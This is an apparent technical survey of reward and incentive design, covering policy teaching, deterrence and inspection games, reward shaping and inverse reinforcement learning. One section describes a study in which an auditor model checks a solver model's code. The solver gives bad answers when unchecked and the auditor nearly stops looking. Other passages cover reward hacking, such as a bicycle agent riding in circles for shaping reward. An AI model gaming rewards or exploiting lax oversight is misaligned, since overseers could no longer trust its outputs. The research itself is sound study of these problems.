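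For example, a robot might earn 1 per step at its charging dock and nothing at a workbench, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can stay where it is or move to the other place. The principal wants it to go to the workbench and stay there, and pays Δ for each step it spends there. Under the target policy, being at the workbench is worth 10Δ and being at the dock is worth 1 + 9Δ. The workbench is better by Δ − 1, so any payment above 1 works. Zhang and Parkes require the target policy to be better than any alternative by at least a small chosen amount. If that amount is 0.1, the payment is 1.1 per step.

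If the principal doesn't know what the dock is worth to the robot, it can guess, offer a payment based on the guess, and observe what the robot does. If the robot stays at the dock despite a payment of 1.1, the principal learns that the dock is worth at least 1.1 more per step than the bench. The principal then discards every guess that conflicts with this and tries again. Zhang and Parkes proved that the procedure ends after a finite number of rounds, either by finding a payment that works or by showing that no payment within the limit does. With some ways of guessing, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the size of the search space. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) also gives conditions for such fast convergence.

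The principal has to learn how large the agent's rewards are, not just which options it prefers. Zhang and Parkes point out that a five-dollar discount will not sway someone buying a car. Their method assumes that the agent's rewards stay the same between rounds and that the principal knows the transition probabilities. If the dock became less attractive halfway through, the principal might already have discarded the guess about the agent's rewards that would now be correct.

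### Leaving a margin

The smallest incentive-compatible payment leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and an alternative, so any small change can lead it to choose the alternative. The principal can guard against this by paying somewhat more.

The action value is the return an agent expects if it takes a particular action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Suppose a shift changes every action value by at most ε. The value of the intended action can fall by at most ε, and the value of the best alternative can rise by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. If the gap was more than 2ε before the shift, the agent still prefers the intended action. The table applies this to the single-stage job, for an agent with correct beliefs.

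| Payment for success | Margin in favour of effort | Smallest increase in the chance of success at which effort still pays | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

Margins have to be larger in long tasks because small errors accumulate. If the reward for each step is off by up to δ, an action's value can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9 this is ten times the error per step, so errors of 0.1 can shift each action's value by up to 1. Two values can shift in opposite directions, so the chosen action's value must exceed every alternative's by more than 2 to guarantee that it stays the best.

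A margin also keeps the agent doing what the principal wanted before the shift, even if the principal no longer wants it. If success stops being worth anything, an agent with a large margin will keep making an effort for longer than one that was nearly indifferent. The warehouse toll had the same weakness after staff moved the pots.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) develops safety margins for bonuses that a leader places in an environment to attract a follower. For example, a network defender might plant fake targets for an attacker. In the paper's simplest example, the follower can go to a goal worth 3, or pass through a square that holds a bonus to reach a goal worth 2. The leader benefits only if the follower visits the square. With a bonus of exactly 1, both routes earn the follower 3, so the leader gets everything or nothing depending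 on how the follower breaks the tie. A bonus of 1.2 has a margin of 0.2, so the plan works unless the follower undervalues the bonus by 0.2 or more.

Wu and colleagues define the margin as the total amount by which the bonuses could change, in any combination, before the intended behaviour stopped being a best response. If an optimal set of bonuses has a positive margin, the leader gets its best possible payoff however the follower breaks ties, and even if the follower misperceives the bonuses by a total of less than the margin. Such a set exists only when the leader can get that payoff without spending its whole budget. In the example, if the budget is exactly 1, no set of bonuses guarantees the leader its best payoff when the follower may break ties against it.

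There is a weaker guarantee for followers that sometimes choose badly. Write τ for the follower's tendency to act at random, |A| for the number of actions, and g for the gap between the follower's best payoff and the next best payoff from a policy without randomness. The leader gets at least this share of its best payoff:

1 − 2τ ln|A| / (g(1 − γ))

With four actions, a gap of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed share is 72 percent at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.04 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

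These guarantees all assume that the leader has the right transition probabilities, so they don't cover a change in the dynamics. They also assume that the leader benefits from visits to exactly the places where it can put bonuses. When it cares about something else, the follower may collect the same bonus on two routes when only one helps the leader, and no bonus will make the follower prefer that route. For this case, Wu and colleagues instead require a margin on the follower's entire reward function.

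### When the calculation becomes hard

When the environment changes, the principal may have to recalculate its payments, so the difficulty of the calculation matters. With one target policy and a known agent, the principal only has to solve linear programs. The calculation is much harder when the principal has a limited budget and must also work out which behaviour to pay for.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They showed that it contains the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose a principal with a budget of 10 can induce three separate tasks. One costs 6 and is worth 7 to the principal, and the other two each cost 5 and are worth 5.5. The first task offers the most value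 for money, but paying for it leaves too little for another. The principal does better with the other two, which are worth 11 together. With a few tasks, the principal can check every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra task. Zhang and Parkes could still solve moderately sized cases, with 20 states and 5 actions.

In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) looked for approximate answers. Their budget limits the sum of all bonuses on offer, whether or not the agent collects them. In one example, the agent's favourite path earns it 8 and the principal 2. A second path would earn them 7 and 3.5, and a third 6 and 5. The agent would take the second path for a bonus of 1, or the third for a bonus of 2. A bonus of 0.99 would not change its choice, so a tiny cut in a bonus can remove its effect.

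Letting the principal go slightly over budget makes a payment easier to find, as well as helping to make it robust. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one state leads to each later state, the algorithm of Ben-Porat and colleagues needs a budget larger by a fraction α to do at least as well as the best plan within the original budget. Halving α multiplies the bound on its running time by eight. They give a similar method for tasks of fixed length with no randomness.

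Ruling out a few actions can be harder than dictating a whole policy. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues study a designer that wants the agent to avoid certain actions in certain states, while changing its rewards as little as possible. Finding even an approximately smallest change is NP-hard. A huge number of policies may avoid the forbidden actions, and the designer has to find one that it can induce with a small change. This difficulty disappears if actions don't affect later states, because the designer can then deal with each state separately.

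Uncertainty about the agent makes the problem harder still. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) considers a principal who has an unlimited budget but doesn't know which of several types the agent is, each with its own rewards. The principal wants to lead the agent to a target at the lowest worst-case cost. If it can adapt its offers to what the agent has done so far, finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete. If it must choose a fixed offer for each situation in advance, the problem is NP-complete. But when one type always requires larger payments than any other, the principal can plan for that type alone using a linear program.

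These results describe worst cases, and many practical problems will be easier. But they suggest that a principal should not count on finding the best new payment quickly after every change.

### Behaviour that no reward can single out

Paying only for being in a place cannot make every behaviour strictly best. In the example of the dock and the workbench, suppose the principal wants the robot to stay wherever it is. Under such payments, the robot strictly prefers staying at the dock only if the dock is worth more than the bench, and the reverse for staying at the bench, so no payment can achieve both. Paying for the action of staying solves the problem. Zhang and Parkes note that payments for actions in states can strictly induce any single policy.

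When the principal would accept several policies but not mixtures of them, there may be no reward that makes only the acceptable policies best. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, give the example of a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. No Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can make all of these policies better than every other policy.

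Suppose a robot comes to one junction and then another, and should turn left at both or right at both. Rewards for the individual turns cannot make both of these routes better than both of the unacceptable ones. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second, after discounting. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the unacceptable routes cannot both earn less than the acceptable ones. If the robot remembers its last turn, its state includes that turn, and the principal can reward the robot for turning the same way again.

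Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that would make exactly those policies best. The share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for when a reward can express three other kinds of aim: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and aims that depend on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

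Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that tests whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and constructs one if it does. But the method needs an exact description of the environment. The full version of the paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), leaves open the case of a designer without such a description.

A shift in the environment can also make it impossible to produce a behaviour with rewards that was possible before. Suppose a left turn at the first junction originally leads to junction A and a right turn leads to junction B. The principal can reward left turns at A and right turns at B, so the robot always turns the same way twice. Then building work makes both turns lead to the same new junction. Unless the robot remembers which way it came, no new set of rewards will make both left-left and right-right better than left-right and right-left.

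## Penalties and the chance of being caught

A penalty deters an agent only if the behaviour it targets is detected. The warehouse sensor missed most breakages, which weakened the charge for them. In many settings, police, tax inspectors or automated monitors choose how often to look, so a change in the penalty can change their behaviour as well as the offender's.

### Size times probability

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time in other ways. Suppose an offence brings an income of Y, and the courts convict with probability p and impose a punishment equivalent to losing f. The offender's expected utility is

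p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U gives the utility of an amount of income. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average income, then only the product pf matters. A 50 percent chance of losing 4 deters them as much as a 1 percent chance of losing 200. Detection is expensive and a larger fine costs society almost nothing, so the cheapest policy for such offenders is to push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match.

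Becker thought real offenders were different. Judges believed that certainty of detection mattered more than severity of punishment, and data on seven kinds of felony in the United States supported this view. In his model, that pattern means offenders like risk, and the best policy then combines a moderate probability of detection with a moderate punishment.

Another reason not to rely on rare, large penalties is that an agent learning only from the rewards it receives can't learn from a penalty it has never experienced. The penalties in the table all average 2 per offence.

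| Chance of detection | Penalty | Chance of 200 offences without a penalty | Offences needed for a 95% chance of at least one penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Almost 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | Almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 200 | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 82% | 2,995 |

If each offence gains the agent 1, a risk-neutral offender who knows these numbers will never offend. But at 1 percent detection, a learner has a 13 percent chance of being rewarded for 200 offences without being penalised once. By then, training may have made the offence a habit, and if training stops then, the agent will keep offending.

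Rare penalties also make the average harder to estimate. After 200 offences, the learner's estimate of the average penalty has a standard error of 0.14 at 50 percent detection and 1.4 at 1 percent. A long training run reduces both problems, since 100,000 offences at 1 percent detection produce about 1,000 penalties.

### When the monitor reacts

In Becker's model, an offender faces a fixed probability of conviction. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this treats the police like the weather, which doesn't respond to people's choices. But police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds, so the chance of being caught can depend on how drivers behave.

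In his example, drivers prefer to speed when police are absent and to obey the limit when police are present. The police prefer to patrol if drivers speed and to stay away if they don't. If each side always makes the same choice, one of them would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side randomises between its two options with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

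The rate of speeding must therefore be the one that makes patrolling just worthwhile for the police. That rate depends on the police's payoffs, not the drivers'. If the fine goes up, drivers slow down at first, but the police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, so drivers speed up again. At the new equilibrium there are fewer patrols and just as much speeding. Rewarding drivers for obeying the limit has the same effect. Tsebelis concluded that a government has to change the police's payoffs to reduce speeding.

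### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to two learning systems. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send an answer for a costly check. The solver has a temptation Ω, which is what it gains from a bad answer, such as a persuasive guess, if nobody checks. It receives r_A if the answer passes or nobody checks it, and r_M if a check finds it bad. If the auditor checks a share a of answers, the solver's gain from behaving well is

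a(r_A − r_M) − Ω

The auditor receives r_catch for finding a bad answer, pays r_audit for every check, and pays a further r_fp if the answer was good. If a share g of answers is good, its gain from a check is

(1 − g)·r_catch − g·r_fp − r_audit

At the mixed equilibrium both gains are zero, so

a = Ω/(r_A − r_M) and g = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

At equilibrium, the audit rate is the temptation divided by the gap between reward and penalty, and the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards. With a temptation of 1 and a gap of 4, the auditor checks 25 percent of answers. If the auditor gains 5 for a catch, loses 1 per check, and loses nothing extra for a false alarm, checking is worthwhile when more than a fifth of answers are bad, so 80 percent of answers are good at equilibrium. The table shows the effect of changing these numbers one at a time.

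| Temptation | Gap between reward and penalty | Cost of a check | Answers checked | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Doubling the gap makes the auditor check half as often and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged. Making checks less rewarding for the auditor worsens the solver's behaviour, even though the solver's own rewards stay the same. A penalty of 3 for false alarms would lower the share of good answers to 50 percent, because errors would have to be more common before checking was worthwhile for the auditor.

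Suppose a shift raises the temptation from 1 to 2, perhaps because users start to prefer confident answers. At the old audit rate, the average penalty for a bad answer is 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the gain is 2, so the solver gives more bad answers. If the auditor is still learning, it finds more errors and checks more often. At the new equilibrium, the auditor checks 50 percent of answers and the solver gives 80 percent good answers, as before. If the auditor is frozen at 25 percent, a solver that keeps learning will eventually give only bad answers. If the temptation rises above 4, no audit rate is high enough to deter bad answers.

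Checks must be more frequent when they sometimes make mistakes. If a check identifies 90 percent of bad answers but also condemns 10 percent of good ones, the difference in expected penalty between a checked bad answer and a checked good one is only 80 percent of what it would be with error-free checks. The equilibrium audit rate then rises from 25 to 31 percent.

### How general is the paradox?

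The result holds only if the auditor can choose to check less. If a computer instead selects 30 percent of answers at random for checking, and the auditor cannot change this, the solver in the first row of the table does best by always behaving well. A larger penalty then deters bad behavior even when the solver would gain more from it, as in Becker's theory. The result also fails if the auditor's reward grows with the penalty, as when inspectors keep part of each fine. Raising the reward for a catch from 5 to 10 in the first row would increase the share of good answers to 90 percent.

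Rauhut (2015) explains in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* that when two sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. People may not reason that far. Rauhut and Junker (2009) used two laboratory experiments in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* to challenge the prediction that harsher punishment leaves crime unchanged. According to Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishment does reduce inspection in laboratory studies, but offenders also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

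It is also unclear whether learners reach the equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that even short-sighted players, who switch to whatever has been working better, end up at the equilibrium rates. Agarwal and colleagues cite later theory showing that common learning rules can circle around a mixed equilibrium without settling there. In such a cycle, the auditor finds less as the solver improves and so checks less, the solver then gets worse, and the auditor starts checking again.

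For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. A principal wants good answers with few checks, but this is not an equilibrium as long as there is any temptation. Since the models adjust gradually, the principal may still be able to keep them close to this state by changing the rewards before the models drift away.

### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. The solver either wrote a Python program for a problem or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The principal valued a correct program at 1, an error that the auditor caught at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected error at −1.

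In each of 80 training rounds, the solver trained for 75 steps while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps. A controller then measured the value of the pair's behaviour on separate problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It drew a random score for each set around that set's recent average value, with a wider spread for sets it had rarely used lately, and picked the set with the highest score.

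There were three baselines. One trained both models with a fixed default set of rewards, one of the controller's eight. Another also trained both models but used only rewards of 0 and 1. The third trained only the solver, for 150 steps per round. The table shows the final share of all samples that were wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call the hallucination rate. This share was 61.9 percent at the start. The rewards in the first row are averages over the 80 rounds, weighted by how often the controller used each set.

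| Training | Solver's reward for abstaining | Solver's reward for an undetected error | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 0.17 | 0.02 | 28.6% |
| Fixed default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Fixed 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |

Changing the rewards therefore led to 52 percent fewer wrong programs than the best baseline, the fixed default. On 400 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the rate of wrong programs was 56.75 percent, which is 32 percent lower than the 84 percent for the model trained on rewards of 0 and 1.

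The reward columns suggest an explanation other than the changes over time. In all three baselines, a solver lost nothing by guessing instead of abstaining unless the auditor caught it and the rewards penalised being caught. The controller's reward sets made guessing worse than abstaining on average. The controller used each set 8 to 11 times and ended with almost equal estimates of their values, so it may not have learned much about which was best. Agarwal and colleagues report no run that switched between the sets at random or kept the rewards fixed at their averages.

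A fixed reward for abstaining can also go badly wrong. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program made almost no errors, because it abstained on 97.5 percent of the held-out samples and on every LiveCodeBench problem.

The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every held-out problem, it failed 86 percent of those on which it would normally have abstained, compared with 58 percent overall. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99 and 85 percent. Its overall failure rate there was about the same as the original model's, so the improvement came mostly from better choices about when to abstain rather than from better programs.

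The cautious solver abstained so often on the new problems in LiveCodeBench that the pair scored lower on the principal's own measure than the original model did. This is partly because the measure gives 0.5 for a mistake that the auditor catches but only 0.1 for an abstention.

Once trained, the solver did not depend much on a good auditor. The value on held-out problems was 0.213 with the final solver and final auditor, 0.176 with the final solver and the original, untrained auditor, and 0.085 with the original solver and the final auditor. These results come from one training run per method, on a task where running a program gives unusually reliable evidence of errors.

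### An auditor that stops looking

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7 percent of the time in a check partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the paradox, in which the auditor loses its reason to look as correct programs become common, but nearly 60 percent of the solver's samples on held-out problems were still wrong. The auditor's own rewards may be a better explanation. It earned 1 for catching an error, but lost 2 for an invalid test and nothing for abstaining. When the auditor abstained, the solver earned the same for a wrong program as for abstaining itself, and more for a correct one.

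They propose a remedy that they have not tested. A judge, such as a human reviewer, would check every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the others, without telling either model in advance which answers it will check. The principal could then penalise the solver for an error and the auditor for missing it. With a judge who is always right, a temptation of 1 and a gap of 8, reviewing more than 12.5 percent of unflagged answers deters the solver even if the auditor never flags anything.

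### When nobody can tell who failed

Sometimes a principal can see that something has failed but cannot find out whose fault it was. Suppose 100 makers each supply one part of a machine that works only if every part does. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A part works 99.9 percent of the time if its maker is careful and 95 percent of the time if its maker is careless. Care costs the maker 20 per part, and a failed machine costs 1,000.

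If the other 99 makers are all careful, there is a 90.6 percent chance that all their parts work. One maker's care therefore raises the machine's chance of working by 0.049 × 0.906, or 4.4 percentage points. Splitting the loss equally would charge each maker 10 per machine failure, so care would save a maker only 0.44 on average. Charging every maker the full 1,000 would raise that saving to 44, which is more than care costs.

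This penalty works without assigning blame, but it is expensive. Even when everyone is careful, 9.5 percent of machines fail, so each maker expects to pay 95 per machine and will want that much more in basic pay. Total charges come to 100 times the damage. Returning the money to the makers in equal shares would refund exactly what each one paid, leaving them no reason to be careful. If the principal keeps the money, it profits from failures. The surplus must therefore go to someone with no influence over the outcome or be destroyed.

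The scheme also works only if failures are rare. If a shift lowers the reliability of the other parts from 99.9 percent to below 99.1 percent each, the machine will probably fail whatever one maker does, and care is worth less than 20 to that maker. If all the makers start out careless, care is worth only 0.3 to any one of them, so the same penalty gives none of them a reason to improve.

Makers that learn would also find it hard to detect the effect of their own care. When the others are careful, one maker's carelessness raises the failure rate from 9.5 to 14 percent. A maker that learns only from its own charges would need to try more than 400 machines with care and the same number without before the difference between the two rates was twice its standard error.

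## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Learning from rare rewards is as slow as learning from rare penalties. A robot rewarded only for reaching the packing table may wander for thousands of steps before it first gets there. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. The aim is to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but carelessly chosen extra rewards do change it.

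### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward again on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

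*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a smaller numerical example. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. Suppose the rider repeats a lap of two steps forward and two back. Each lap earns −4 without the extra reward and 6 − 4 = 2 with it. There is no discounting, so enough laps will earn more than the 100 at the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward step solves the problem, because each lap then earns −4 again.

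### Paying for changes in potential

The general form of this solution uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

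[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and the differences in return between policies do not change.

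The table applies this to the rider's lap, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6 at the three positions.

| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9, discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.70 |
| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.16 |
| From 6 to 3 | 0 | −3 | −2.67 |
| From 3 to 0 | 0 | −3 | −2.19 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Individual moves still earn a positive reward, which helps the agent learn. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against concluding from the result that loops generate no shaping reward. At γ = 0.9, a lap that starts from the position with potential 6 earns a shaping reward of −2.06. But this gives the agent no reason to avoid loops, since an agent that starts there will lose a total of 6 in the long run whatever it does.

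### Safe under any dynamics

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a potential-based reward never changes which policies are best. The sum above shows why, without assuming anything about how the environment responds to actions. The paper also proves that for any other shaping reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward under which no policy that is best with shaping is also best without it. *Robusta* (2021) restates this second result in full.

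Other kinds of shaping reward can still be harmless in a particular environment, as Bahrpeyma points out. Suppose a robot travels to the packing table along a corridor of one-way doors and earns a bonus of 3 for each step forward. It cannot go back to collect a bonus twice, so the bonuses add the same total to every trip and do no harm. Then staff open a passage that leads back to the start. With the rewards from Klassen's example, a robot that keeps learning will now earn more by going in circles, even though the bonus has not changed. With a potential-based reward, no new passage can create a profitable loop of this kind.

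The theorem protects only against harm from the shaping reward itself. If the task reward includes the warehouse toll of 2, which became too low when staff moved the pots, the robot will make the same mistake with shaping as without it. The theorem doesn't help a frozen agent after a shift, because the agent no longer learns from any reward.

### Rewards that agree in only one environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a weaker kind of equivalence, in which two reward functions give the same average reward for every action in every state under one set of transition probabilities but may give different averages under another.

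Suppose a robot can push a cart towards a dock, and the cart arrives half the time. One reward gives the robot 1 for each push, and another gives it 2 only if the cart arrives. Both average 1 per push, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the floor becomes uneven and only a fifth of carts arrive, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 0.4. A robot that could get 0.7 by doing something else would keep pushing under the first reward and stop under the second.

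Similarly, the warehouse toll and the charge per broken pot penalized the robot equally on average until staff moved the pots.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards with the same averages in training can have averages that differ by any amount in deployment. For any true reward, any change in transition probabilities between training and deployment, and any numbers chosen for the actions whose outcomes change, there is a reward that matches the true reward's averages in training and has the chosen numbers as its averages for those actions in deployment.

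The proof only requires solving two equations. For the cart, let x be the reward when it arrives and y the reward when it doesn't. Matching the true reward in training requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and making the average −10 on the uneven floor requires 0.2x + 0.8y = −10. The solution is x = 19.3 and y = −17.3. For an average of 100 instead, the solution is x = −164 and y = 166. Two different probability distributions over outcomes always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

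This freedom disappears if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. But such a reward cannot include a penalty for a pot that breaks during the move. Adding a state for "has just broken a pot" would solve this, though the designer would then need data about when the robot enters that state.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

These equivalences matter most when nobody writes the reward down. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, such as a skilled operator steering a robot. Researchers hope that this reward will transfer to new conditions better than a copy of the operator's movements would. However, many rewards explain the same behaviour, and these rewards may lead to different actions when conditions change.

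Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data cannot determine about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Their results for comparisons assume that a person choosing between two options makes mistakes according to a known formula, with more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

| Data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best in that environment |
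| An expert's policy, where better actions are more likely | Potential-based shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potentials at every starting state, and rewards for moves no run can include |
| Noisy comparisons of runs and parts of runs, however short | Only the rewards for moves that are impossible in that environment |

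On this account, comparisons are a better basis for transfer than demonstrations because they can distinguish a push that works from one that fails. But if a change in the environment makes a previously impossible move possible, even perfect comparison data contain no information about that move's reward.

Potential-based shaping is safe under any dynamics, but ambiguity about it becomes harmful if the inference method assigns the shaping reward to the action instead of the next state. Suppose a shelf, a middle point and a packing table have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and there is no discounting. Shaping then adds 3 for each move towards the table. If one button always moves the robot that way, the method may assign the 3 to each press of that button, which fits the operator's behaviour equally well. If an engineer then swaps the buttons, the inferred reward gives 3 for every press that moves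 the robot away from the table, and the robot can stay at the shelf and receive 3 per press.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate the two parts. It trains one network to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its steps indistinguishable from the expert's. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the first network scores each step with

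f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. If the designer gives g only the state as input, g cannot store a reward for an action such as pressing a button. If the true reward also depends only on the state, g recovers it up to a constant.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced the method, reports that its rewards transferred well to changed environments, while those from unmodified inverse reinforcement learning tended to be brittle. However, if some actions are undesirable in themselves, for example because they use more energy, a reward that depends only on states will be wrong even before the environment changes.

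### Watching the expert in two environments

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity without this restriction. If the engineer swaps the buttons and the operator then switches to the other one, the operator's aim was to reach the table, not to press a particular button. Each environment's demonstrations rule out some rewards, leaving only those rewards that fit the demonstrations in both.

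The two environments have to differ enough for the recovered reward to transfer well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the reward can transfer poorly even when exact data from both environments would determine it up to a constant. They measured how different the environments are by the principal angles between their transition laws, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. For two experts, the second principal angle controls how well the recovered reward transfers, and a larger angle is better.

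If each environment narrowed the possible rewards to a line, the true reward would be where the lines cross, and the angle between them would determine how much an error in one line moves the estimate. If limited data shift one line sideways by 1 millimetre, the crossing point moves by 1 millimetre when the lines are at right angles, but by more than 11 millimetres when they meet at 5 degrees. Two nearly identical warehouses would therefore give a poor estimate of the reward in practice, even though they would identify it in theory.

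Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose the environments in which to collect demonstrations. In a robotics laboratory, changing the friction or mass of an object can be easy, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in every available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the next choices. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

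After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in the worst of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In environments outside this set, some of the error may never disappear. In experiments, the method learned a reward that transferred as well as those from the alternatives, with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

These guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally for it, with a known amount of randomness. If the expert falls short of this, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. But if the list of features left out broken pots, for example, no choice of floor or friction would reveal how much the operator cared about them.

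### Episodes that end

The cancellation that makes shaping safe leaves one term at the end of the path, γᵀΦ(s_T), which may not shrink to zero in a task that ends after a limited number of steps. Suppose a robot can finish at table A, worth 5, or table B, worth 4. If the potential is 0 at the start, 0 at table A and 2 at table B, the totals without discounting are 5 for A and 6 for B, so shaping has reversed the choice.

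The usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every state where the task can end. The robot then loses any shaping reward it still has on the last step. A time limit needs similar treatment, because otherwise the robot can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. A potential learned by a network may not be zero where it needs to be, so Bahrpeyma stresses that the designer has to impose this condition explicitly.

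### Potentials that change

Designers often want to revise the potential as the agent learns. Suppose a loading bay's potential falls from 5 to 3 while the robot is there. The robot received 5 when it arrived, so if it gives up only 3 when it leaves, it keeps 2 just because the potential changed during its stay. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policy stays the same if the robot gives up the same 5 it received. In symbols, the shaping reward for step k must be γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

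Bahrpeyma explains how this can go wrong in common training systems, which store past steps and reuse them. If the system updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the usual form. However, each revision of the potential then changes the learner's problem somewhat, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner will adapt.

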